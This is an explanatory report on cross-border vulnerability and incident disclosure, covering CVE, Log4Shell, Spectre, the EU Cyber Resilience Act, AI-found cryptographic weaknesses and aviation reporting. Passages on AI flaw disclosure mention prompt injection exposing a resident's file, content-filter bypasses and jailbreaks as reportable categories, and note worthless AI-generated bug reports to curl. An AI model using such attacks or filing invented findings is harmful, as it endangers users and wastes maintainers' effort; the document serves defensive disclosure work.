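A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228, lets a researcher in Hangzhou, a vendor in California and an IT team in Germany know they are discussing the same vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the CVE system since 1999 with money from the US government.

MITRE has authorised several hundred organisations in dozens of countries, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to issue CVE identifiers within an agreed scope. Most are vendors covering their own products, and others are national cybersecurity teams, open-source foundations and companies that handle bug reports. The finder of a vulnerability can ask MITRE for an identifier if no authority covers the product, or if the vendor refuses to admit that the vulnerability exists.

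A vulnerability in shared code normally gets one identifier, however many products contain the code. A city can therefore search its suppliers' advisories for that identifier. The AI incident databases have no equivalent identifier to link 12 benefits offices that use the same faulty model.

### One component inside many products

Most software contains components that other people wrote. If the upload page's weakness were in a free file-handling library, the integrator could protect its own customers, but the weakness would remain in every other product that used the library.

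FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) deals with such cases. FIRST is an international association of security response teams. Help Net Security's *FIRST releases updated coordination principles for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* explains that the guidelines are meant for vulnerabilities that could affect many vendors and technologies at once. They recommend that vendors:

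- build processes and relationships before they need them;
- communicate clearly and consistently;
- build and maintain trust;
- minimise the exposure of everyone affected;
- respond quickly if details come out early;
- use a coordinator when appropriate.

The advice to minimise exposure is hard to follow, because each additional vendor who knows about the vulnerability can protect more customers but might also leak it. If each company independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five companies and about 63% with 100.

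Vendors also have to release their fixes at roughly the same time, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of one product to find the weakness, then exploit it in products that don't have a fix yet. This is particularly difficult for open-source projects, whose developers often write fixes in public. Such projects may also have no paid security staff. OpenSSF's *Guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure for open source software projects* gives instructions to maintainers, and there is a separate guide for finders.

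### Log4Shell

In November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, found a vulnerability in Log4j, a free Java component that programs use to record events. If an attacker got a program to record specially written text, for example by entering it as a username, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. The vulnerability became known as Log4Shell and received the highest possible severity score.

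Chen reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the report reached the right people in another country on the first attempt. The volunteers began fixing the flaw in Log4j's public code repository. On 8 December, Chen warned them that people were already discussing the details on Chinese social media. Working attack code appeared publicly the next day, and Apache released the fixed version on 10 December, 16 days after the report.

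The embargo may have failed well before that. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, later found signs of an attack on 1 December. The first fix was also incomplete. Apache released three more versions before the end of the month, so a careful IT department could have updated the same component four times in three weeks.

Several organisations measured how long the fix took to spread.

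| When | Who measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Google's open-source security team | 35,863 Java packages depended on Log4j, more than 8% of those in the main public repository |
| October 2022 | Tenable, a security company | 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable device or program |
| August to November 2023 | Veracode, a security company | 2.8% of 38,278 applications still used a version vulnerable to Log4Shell |

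Google's count included packages that used only a harmless part of Log4j. A narrower count a few days later found about 17,000 packages that depended on the vulnerable part, and a quarter of those had a fixed version. Tenable's and Veracode's figures describe their customers, who may be more careful than average. The figures also measure different things, so the fall from 72% to 2.8% doesn't show how much progress organisations made in a year. An organisation with 10,000 computers counts towards Tenable's 72% even if it has fixed all but one.

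Google's count also helps to explain the delay. In more than 80% of the affected packages, Log4j was at least two levels down, inside a component of a component. The maintainer at each level usually has to release a new version before the maintainer at the next level can finish theirs. These waits add up even when nobody is especially slow. For example, if a library's maintainer takes five days, the integrator takes 20 and the city tests for 14, the city is exposed for 39 days after the original fix.

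Tenable found that 29% of the affected devices and programs became vulnerable again after their owners had fixed them, for example because someone installed a product containing an old version of Log4j. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It reported in 2022 that one American government department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. Much of the work in such a response is finding out which products contain the vulnerable component.

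### China's 48-hour rule

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of the vulnerability on 9 December 2021 from another organisation, not from Alibaba Cloud. Later that month, it suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing cyber threat information. The company said it had not realised at first how serious the vulnerability was.

Rules that took effect in September 2021 require a company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product to report it to the ministry within two days. If the problem is in a component from another supplier, the company must also tell that supplier immediately. Finders may not give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider.

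The rules allowed Chen to email Apache because Apache provides Log4j. Alibaba Cloud may not have broken the two-day rule, since it used Log4j but did not make it, and the rules only encourage those who find flaws in products they don't make to report them to the ministry. Still, the suspension made clear to Chinese companies with security teams that the ministry expected such reports.

Under a two-day deadline, the ministry would have known by 26 November, 13 days before the attack code became public. It could have used that time to prepare Chinese hospitals and banks, and could also have told China's intelligence services. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares vulnerability reports with bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence agency. The US review board found no evidence that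 China had exploited Log4Shell before it became public, but worried that the rule would give the government early knowledge of other vulnerabilities.

For a foreign public body, the ban on telling foreigners may matter more than the deadline. If a Chinese researcher found a weakness in a product used by a ministry in Nairobi, the researcher could tell the vendor and the Chinese authorities but couldn't warn the ministry until the details were public. Until then, the ministry would depend on the vendor to warn it.

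### Who heard early about Spectre and Meltdown

Western companies have also told some foreign customers about vulnerabilities before telling governments. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about weaknesses, later known as Spectre and Meltdown, that let a program read data the processor should have kept from it. The weaknesses were most worrying for cloud hosts, which may run different customers' programs on the same processor.

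The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, seven months after the first report, but press coverage forced them to do so on 3 January. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned a small group of customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but had not told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of the vulnerabilities from the news.

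Intel had some good reasons to keep the group small. Computer makers and cloud hosts had to build and test fixes, and most government departments couldn't have done much before those fixes were ready. Intel also told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. It had planned to brief others, including the US government, but the news came out early.

Critics thought the Chinese government had probably learned of the weaknesses through the companies Intel told, though there is no public proof of this. Intel's choice of companies also favoured large customers. Joyent, a smaller American cloud host, had to start its work months after its bigger competitors.

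Intel's secrecy also made the public advice worse. CERT/CC, the organisation best known for coordinating such cases, had no advance warning, and its first notice recommended replacing the affected processors. This was impractical for almost everyone, and CERT/CC soon advised installing updates instead.

A government may want early notice of a vulnerability for attack as well as defence. Agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) protect their own country's networks and break into those of others. A vendor that told every government in advance would give each of them a chance to use the weakness before it was fixed. If the vendor told only its home government, foreign customers would have reason to wonder whether that government had used the weakness in the meantime. It might be best to tell national response teams that have no intelligence role, but in many countries the response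 team is part of an intelligence agency or works closely with one.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to tell governments when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. The Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software sold in the EU, and applies to foreign manufacturers too.

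The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform that sends it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, so a city that uses the product should hear from it directly.

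| | China's rules | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Any vulnerability in its product | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| First report | Within 2 days | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives it | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA |
| Faulty component from someone else | Tell the supplier immediately | Tell the maker or maintainer, from 11 December 2027 |
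| Telling foreigners before publication | Only the product's provider | No similar ban |

If a foreign manufacturer has no main office in the EU, the location of its authorised representative normally determines which national team receives the report. That team must pass the report on to teams in other member states where the product is available, but it can delay this for security reasons. If an American manufacturer's representative is in Dublin, for example, German officials could receive the report from the Irish team. Reports of AI incidents take an equally indirect route, but without the same legal duty to pass them on.

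From December 2027, when most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begins to apply, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to the person or organisation that maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code where appropriate. An integrator that repaired its own copy of the file-handling library, for example, would have to share the repair with the library's maintainer. The AI Act has no equivalent duty to tell the maintainer.

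Dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour rule in an open letter in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating it. They feared that many government bodies would hold details of unfixed vulnerabilities, which spies or criminals might then obtain. The rule covers only exploited vulnerabilities, which reduces the danger because at least one attacker already knows about each of them. This limit also means that most vulnerabilities researchers find never reach a government under the Act.

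By early December the reporting duty was less than three months old, too new to judge. If a manufacturer reported a vulnerability on 11 September and had a fix 60 days later, its final report was not due until 24 November. The number of reports would be little help anyway. It would be more useful to know how many users installed a fix sooner because of a report.

The Act might not cover the heating assistant. It applies to software on a caseworker's computer and to remote services which that software needs to function. It generally doesn't cover a service that residents use only through a website, but the NIS2 directive may apply instead. The Act also exempts products made exclusively for national security or defence.

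### The CVE programme's money and workload

These arrangements all depend to some extent on CVE identifiers, and the CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025. In a letter that leaked on 15 April, MITRE warned that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA, which funds the programme, extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment.

Few foreign governments had planned for this. Their scanning tools, national databases and purchasing rules used a numbering system that one American agency could stop paying for. Within a day of the letter, some of the programme's board members announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to diversify the programme's funding. In May 2025 ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which cross-references CVE identifiers but does not replace them. The programme outlasted the 11-month extension and was still issuing identifiers in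 summer 2026, including those for the JFrog weaknesses.

The programme published about 40,000 identifiers in 2024 and more than 48,000 in 2025. Each identifier is only a number with a short description. A separate American database, the National Vulnerability Database, adds the severity scores and lists of affected products that many automated tools need. Its staff fell far behind in early 2024 and were still struggling with the backlog a year later. A city could scan its systems every night and still miss a known vulnerability because nobody had yet added the affected product to the database.

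AI tools generate both genuine and false vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports to the project described a real vulnerability. In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying people for finding vulnerabilities, largely because of worthless AI-generated reports. But he also praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl. Better models should produce fewer false reports, but they will also find more real vulnerabilities for maintainers to fix. Every deployer then has to install the fixes.

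### Cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026

AI models have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. Some of these discoveries were published as ordinary research. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attacks didn't affect any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

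Other findings concerned cryptography already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in it while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not publish their methods, the exact discovery dates or the names of the affected algorithms.

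| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies tell US officials in private |
| Before 2 December | Large technology companies receive private briefings |
| 2 December | US agencies tell the public that AI companies have found weaknesses, without naming the companies |
| 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirms the discovery |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say that they made the discoveries |

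*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions involved the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, reported unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The NSA then issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected.

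Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the warning after private briefings, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026), which quoted Axios. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had heard something it could not yet fully share.

Britain learned of an encryption threat from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms involved and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

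EU officials appear to have known less. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a summary of a Politico article, describes them comparing risks and reassuring the public without enough reliable information. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, expected Europe to receive the most important details late. The summary doesn't rule out classified briefings for individual EU governments. But if it is right, companies that run cloud services for European public bodies were briefed before some of the officials responsible for protecting those bodies.

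This reverses what happened with Spectre and Meltdown, when some foreign companies knew in advance and the US government learned from the news. It is closer to the outcome China's rules are meant to produce, in which the home government hears first. The companies don't say in their statement whether any law required them to report.

The companies and the government had a better case for secrecy here than Intel did. No vendor can patch a weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to move to another one. Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US versions of these standards. An IT department can therefore start replacing its encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old kind.

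It can't easily decide what to replace first, though. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told operators of sensitive American systems to remove several encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on a family of post-quantum methods, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Because of the secrecy, many people were unsure whether the NSA meant that research. The companies later said that the warning and the research were unrelated. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was. US agencies had said on the day of the warning that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

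The government and the companies may also disagree about further research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did so. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, adds that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

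Much of the repair may reach ordinary users without their having to decide anything. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates will get the improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. A city whose assistant runs on a large cloud may also get part of the protection automatically, but its staff would have to find and replace the old encryption on any server the city runs itself.

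## Whether vulnerability disclosure works for AI models

If a researcher reports the badly protected upload page in the heating assistant, the integrator can repeat the attack, change the code and check that the attack no longer works. These steps are much harder when the flaw is the model's tendency to ignore the second of two exceptions in a rule. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if flaws in machine-learning models got CVE identifiers. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argued that such flaws differ enough from conventional software flaws to need their own process.

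### How a model flaw differs from a vulnerability

| | Software vulnerability | Model flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Affected version | An advisory lists the versions, and customers can check theirs | The flaw may also depend on the integrator's instructions and documents and on the developer's filters |
| Test | The same input usually gives the same result | The same question may get a wrong answer one time in ten |
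| Fix | New code closes the weakness | Retraining makes the error rarer and may cause other errors |
| Other products | Those that contain the same code | Possibly other developers' models, which share no code |

These differences between software and AI models are partly a matter of degree. Some software bugs also appear only now and then, and Apache's first fix for Log4Shell was incomplete, but intermittent faults and incomplete fixes are normal with models.

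Suppose the model gets the heating question wrong 10% of the time. An engineer who asks it once has a 90% chance of seeing no error, and one who asks ten times still has a 35% chance. It takes 44 attempts to bring that chance below 1%. If a report doesn't include how often the error occurs, the developer could easily close it as impossible to reproduce.

Showing that a fix has worked is just as hard. If the engineer asks the retrained model 300 questions and sees no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 50,000 such questions a year would produce 500 wrong answers.

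### Standard reports and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, proposes a system for disclosing flaws in AI. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and host it concerned. The proposal grew out of a 2024 workshop, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

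*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems, draws on consultations with 49 experts and introduces an open-source reporting form. It found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and in which country. Of these details, most forms collected only the model's name. There was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

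The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs cases involving such material to specialised authorities. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The system doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less useful target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws.

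Since July 2026, reports sent through FLARE-AI can also reach CERT/CC. Its staff and a specialist AI team at Carnegie Mellon review the reports and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. This is the closest thing so far to the coordination centre. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, said that someone who finds a problem in one model is "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators". CERT/CC had already written in its disclosure guide that many of the problems it first saw with internet-connected devices also affect AI systems.

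It is too early to tell whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations. They did not cover flaws that spread through fine-tuned models or through services like the heating assistant that call someone else's model, which they leave for future work. The form also doesn't produce reports in the format a regulator such as the AI Office requires, so an integrator would have to file a separate report with the regulator.

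Companies have made less progress in telling one another about incidents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve AI security. Sharing information and incident reports ranked second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but the participants did the ranking. MITRE collects reports of attacks on AI systems from any company, using the 53-field form. A wrong answer about an allowance would not belong there, because it does not involve an attack.

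### What developers agree to look at

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI problems. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common types of problem.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
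|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, where an attacker's text takes over the model's instructions | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations, or invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The student's wrong answer is closest to the last row. Companies that excluded AI problems most often said the problems had no measurable effect on security or were expected behaviour. Five policies mentioned problems that nobody could reliably reproduce. OpenAI argued that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty programme because they are not separate weaknesses that the company can fix directly.

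A company that excludes AI problems from its disclosure policy may still read reports about them. Eight companies, including OpenAI, offered another route for reporting AI problems, without a reward. The code editor Cursor had fixed AI vulnerabilities even though its policy didn't mention them. Piao and colleagues studied what companies wrote, up to August 2025, and couldn't see how the companies handled reports.

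Where someone sends the report also matters. About half of the companies that develop models mentioned AI problems in their policies, but only 17% of other AI companies did. Someone who finds a flaw in the city's assistant is more likely to contact the integrator, whose policy probably doesn't cover it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another developer's model either forward such reports or tell people which model they use. The second option would be easy for a public service, because the city could print the developer's name and reporting address next to its own.

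### Protection for people who test models

A researcher who tests a model without permission may break its terms of use or a law against computer misuse. To encourage reports, some companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that didn't.

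A company can waive only its own legal claims. If an integrator in Germany tests an American developer's model on another company's cloud, it may need permission from both companies, and neither can prevent a German prosecutor from bringing charges. The integrator also risks losing its account if the tests look like abuse. Repeated questions about heating allowances probably won't look like abuse, but attempts to get forbidden content might. A suspension could take the city's assistant offline, so the integrator should test from a separate account and tell the host beforehand.

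### CVE identifiers for AI products

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in nearly the same words, but they include policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Most of the heating assistant's problems meet Longpre and colleagues' definition but not the CVE Program's.

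| Problem with the assistant | Would it get a CVE identifier? |
|---|---|
| An outsider can replace the rulebook | Yes, if the product is publicly available |
| Prompt injection exposes another resident's file | Probably, as a weakness in the integrator's application |
| A user gets past the model's content filter | Probably not, because the rules generally exclude ways around "inherently imperfect" detection |
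| The model ignores the second exception | No, because this has no effect on security |

Specialists have disagreed about cases like the middle two. The CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" when a CVE working group surveyed people about which AI problems deserved identifiers. In October 2025 the group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. The AI chip and software maker NVIDIA similarly argues that assigning an identifier to an individual model is usually a mistake. Focusing on applications makes sense for security, because an integrator can often prevent a leak by limiting which files the model can open. It is less helpful when the model's reasoning is at fault and every integrator has to discover that separately.

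The rules do forbid refusing an identifier only because a product uses AI. They also contain a duty that the EU AI Act lacks. If a supplier that issues CVE identifiers learns of a vulnerability in another such supplier's component, it must notify that supplier. OpenAI issues identifiers for security problems that outsiders find in its products (OpenAI, 2025). An integrator with the same status would have to tell OpenAI about a vulnerability in an OpenAI component, but it would not have to report the misread exception.

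Products that don't share the vulnerable code should get different identifiers. If models from three developers had the same vulnerability for similar reasons, it would probably get three identifiers, and a customer who searched for one might miss the other two.

OpenAI and Anthropic recently gained a further, temporary role in the CVE Program, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Under the six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, AI companies can issue identifiers for vulnerabilities that they discover with AI in other people's software. The pilot should help with the growing number of ordinary bugs, but it doesn't cover flaws in the companies' own models.

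### A report from Germany

Suppose the German integrator suspects that the model, which runs on an American company's cloud, ignores the second exception to a rule. The integrator writes a fictional benefits rule, invents claimants, and runs four tests of 200 questions each.

| Test | Wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The live assistant, with both exceptions in its rulebook | 30 |
| The model alone, with both exceptions in the question | 26 |
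| The model alone, with only the first exception | 1 |
| Another developer's model, with both exceptions | 11 |

The difference between the first two results is small enough to be chance, so the integrator's own instructions are probably not the main cause. The third result suggests that the second exception causes the trouble. The fourth is a reason to tell the other developer too. The integrator can now write a report that an engineer in San Francisco could use, but secrecy or data law may keep the integrator from sending everything.

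| What the report should contain | Why the developer needs it | What may block it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, host, region and settings | Another version may behave differently | A ministry may classify which model it uses |
| Questions, answers and correct answers, with a translation | To repeat the test and recognise the error | Data protection and benefits secrecy, if the questions come from real residents |
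| The assistant's instructions and documents | To rule out a mistake by the integrator | Trade secrets or official secrecy |
| Number of attempts and errors | To know how many attempts a fair test needs | Usually nothing |
| Times and request numbers | To find any stored records | The host may have deleted the records, or they may contain personal data |
| Whom the integrator has told, and whether the flaw is public | To coordinate with the other companies | A confidentiality clause |

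Using invented claimants solves much of the privacy problem, as long as the error also occurs with them. The second test likewise reduces the secrecy problem, because it reproduces the error without the city's documents. A ministry with an isolated installation could ask its integrator to repeat the test on the public version of the model and report only that result.

Agents are harder to investigate this way. If an agent had rejected a claim on its own, the developer might need to know which files it opened, which tools it used and what it wrote while planning. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public incident databases usually lack such records because they can be sensitive. They distinguish between what a report should include and what companies should keep for investigators who ask for it. A city following this approach would send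 the developer a short report at once and keep the full logs where an authorised investigator could read them.

Suppose the developer retrains the model and the new version gives 3 wrong answers out of 200 instead of 26. The integrator should still keep an instruction about second exceptions and check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else. Offices in South Korea and Kenya that use the old version get no benefit until someone moves them to the new one, and replacing an isolated or downloaded copy may take even longer.

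A warning could reach them much sooner. While it is working on the new model, the developer could publish a list of the affected versions, the test, and a sentence for integrators to add to their instructions. The cloud host could email this to every account that uses those versions. It should be able to identify the accounts from its billing records without reading any conversations. The Korean integrator would need to repeat the test in Korean, because the error may be more or less common in another language. Since the flaw would have no CVE identifier, the developer should give it a reference number.

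### Publicity for flaws that nobody can fix

If a flaw has no complete fix, the embargo may never end, or publication may help attackers for as long as people use the model. Google, for example, says that preventing jailbreaks entirely "may be completely infeasible".

The CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists, partly because customers may need to protect themselves in other ways. That argument applies well to the heating assistant, because an attacker gains little from knowing that it misreads exceptions, while a city that knows can have staff check those cases. It applies less well to a method of getting a model's help with a weapon. The developer could publish which models are affected and how serious the problem is, and give the method only to those who need it for testing. Integrators outside that group would have to trust the developer's assessment,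 which seems acceptable for a dangerous method but not for a wrong answer about benefits.

### Too many weak reports

If reporting flaws became easier, developers might receive more reports than they could read. Participants at a July forum on AI-discovered vulnerabilities, held by the CVE Program (2026), described duplicate reports, false alarms and invented findings, and said that the workload was hard to sustain. Speakers asked for short reports with evidence, a test and, where possible, a proposed fix.

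One advantage of model flaws is that if a report contains 200 questions with their correct answers, the developer's software can run the questions automatically before anyone reads the report. Duplicate reports, which add little for software bugs, can also be useful for model flaws. A tenth report of the misread exception, from another country and in another language, shows how widespread the flaw is.

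The advice charity can't supply 200 test questions, though, and a strict filter would reject its report about three students. Longpre and colleagues faced the same conflict when they designed their form, because reporters wanted it short and developers wanted detail. In a government chain, the integrator could resolve this conflict by accepting the charity's account as it is and building the test itself. The city would have to pay for that work, so the contract should cover it.

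### Disagreement over what counts as a flaw

A developer might reply that 26 errors in 200 is a known limitation of its model. The travel company Skyscanner, for instance, describes some AI problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Longpre and colleagues accept that any definition of a flaw depends partly on disputable judgements about how AI should behave.

One way to settle such disputes is to write down beforehand what the model should do, which organisers tried at the DEF CON security conference in 2024. Participants received a description of a model's purpose and limits, and had to show statistically that the model fell short of it. An independent panel heard the disputes. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that the method is feasible, though several of them co-wrote the study of it. The CVE system uses a simpler method. It marks a record as "disputed" and publishes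 an explanation so that customers can judge for themselves.

A city can avoid some of the argument by agreeing with its integrator on a limit, such as 2 wrong answers out of 200 on a shared set of questions. The developer could still call 26 errors normal, but the integrator would have to correct the answers, use another model or take the assistant offline.

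## How other industries report incidents across borders

Aviation has a supply chain much like the heating assistant's. An Indonesian airline may fly an American plane with a sensor that a repair shop in Florida has refurbished. The airline, the manufacturer and the repair shop answer to different governments. If the plane crashes, a treaty sets out who investigates and whom to notify, so officials don't have to look in a contract. Makers of medical devices and cars also have to report across borders, as do health ministries during an outbreak. For some of these systems, researchers have measured how many reports arrive.

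### Five states and one investigation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs international civil aviation, and its annexes contain the technical rules. *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), issued by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, assigns five roles to states after an accident, and one country can hold several of them.

| State of | Which country that is | Nearest match for the heating assistant |
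|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The one where the accident happens | Germany |
| Registry | The one whose official register lists the aircraft | No close match |
| The operator | The airline's home country | Germany, because the city uses the assistant |
| Design | The home of the company responsible for the design | The United States |
| Manufacture | The home of the company that does the final assembly | The integrator's country |

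The state of occurrence must notify the other four states "with a minimum of delay", in plain language, and may not wait for missing details. If it doesn't know about a serious incident, the state of registry or the state of the operator must tell it. States that receive the notice must reply with any relevant information they have about the aircraft and crew.

The state of occurrence also runs the investigation, unless it delegates the work. Each of the other four may send an accredited representative, and the manufacturer's engineers can attend as that representative's advisers. They may examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and receive the documents, but they may not reveal findings without the investigating state's consent. A country with no aircraft industry can therefore draw on the designer's expertise while still running the investigation. If it has no laboratory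 for the recorders, it can use another country's.

Air accident investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, and they investigate only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries must normally keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of court and disciplinary cases, although a designated authority can make exceptions. By contrast, an integrator that reports under the AI Act may be disclosing its own failure to the body that can fine it.

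Under Annex 13, investigators can send urgent safety recommendations abroad at any stage of an investigation. The country that receives one has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. The annex also covers near misses, since it says that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result".

This system developed slowly. ICAO adopted the first version of Annex 13 in 1951, and in 1962 its assembly was still urging countries to tell the state of manufacture about accidents.

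### Fault reports before anyone crashes

Annex 8 covers the more common case, in which a part keeps failing but no plane has crashed. When a country first registers a foreign type of aircraft, it tells the state of design, so that state knows whom to warn.

For large aircraft, the state of registry must make sure that reports of faults and defects reach the company responsible for the design. Reports of engine faults go to both the engine's designer and the aircraft's designer. The state of design needs a system for receiving these reports, deciding whether to act, developing a remedy and announcing it. It sends mandatory instructions to every country that has registered the type. Each country either adopts the instructions or makes its own assessment.

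Annex 8 sets similar duties for modifications. If a company in another country designed the modification, that country must have a system for making mandatory safety information about it available to every state in the convention. The closest AI equivalent to such a modification would be an integrator's fine-tuned version of a model.

*Defect reporting* (2022), from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, traces the regulator's reporting system to this international duty, which covers airlines, designers and maintenance companies. Rules published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, require companies that hold design approvals to analyse reports, including voluntary ones, for adverse trends.

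If aviation's reporting rules applied to the heating assistant, the student error would be reported to both the integrator and the developer. Offices in Seoul and Nairobi would get the developer's correction because their governments would have told the United States that they used the model.

Politics can interrupt this flow. An ICAO assembly working paper warns that political and economic measures may affect safety support, and it calls on every state to acknowledge safety instructions from the state of design. Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting Russian airlines in 2022 because of sanctions. So even aviation is not fully protected from the kind of order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

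### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS relied on that sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Indonesian investigators later criticised the program's reliance on the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

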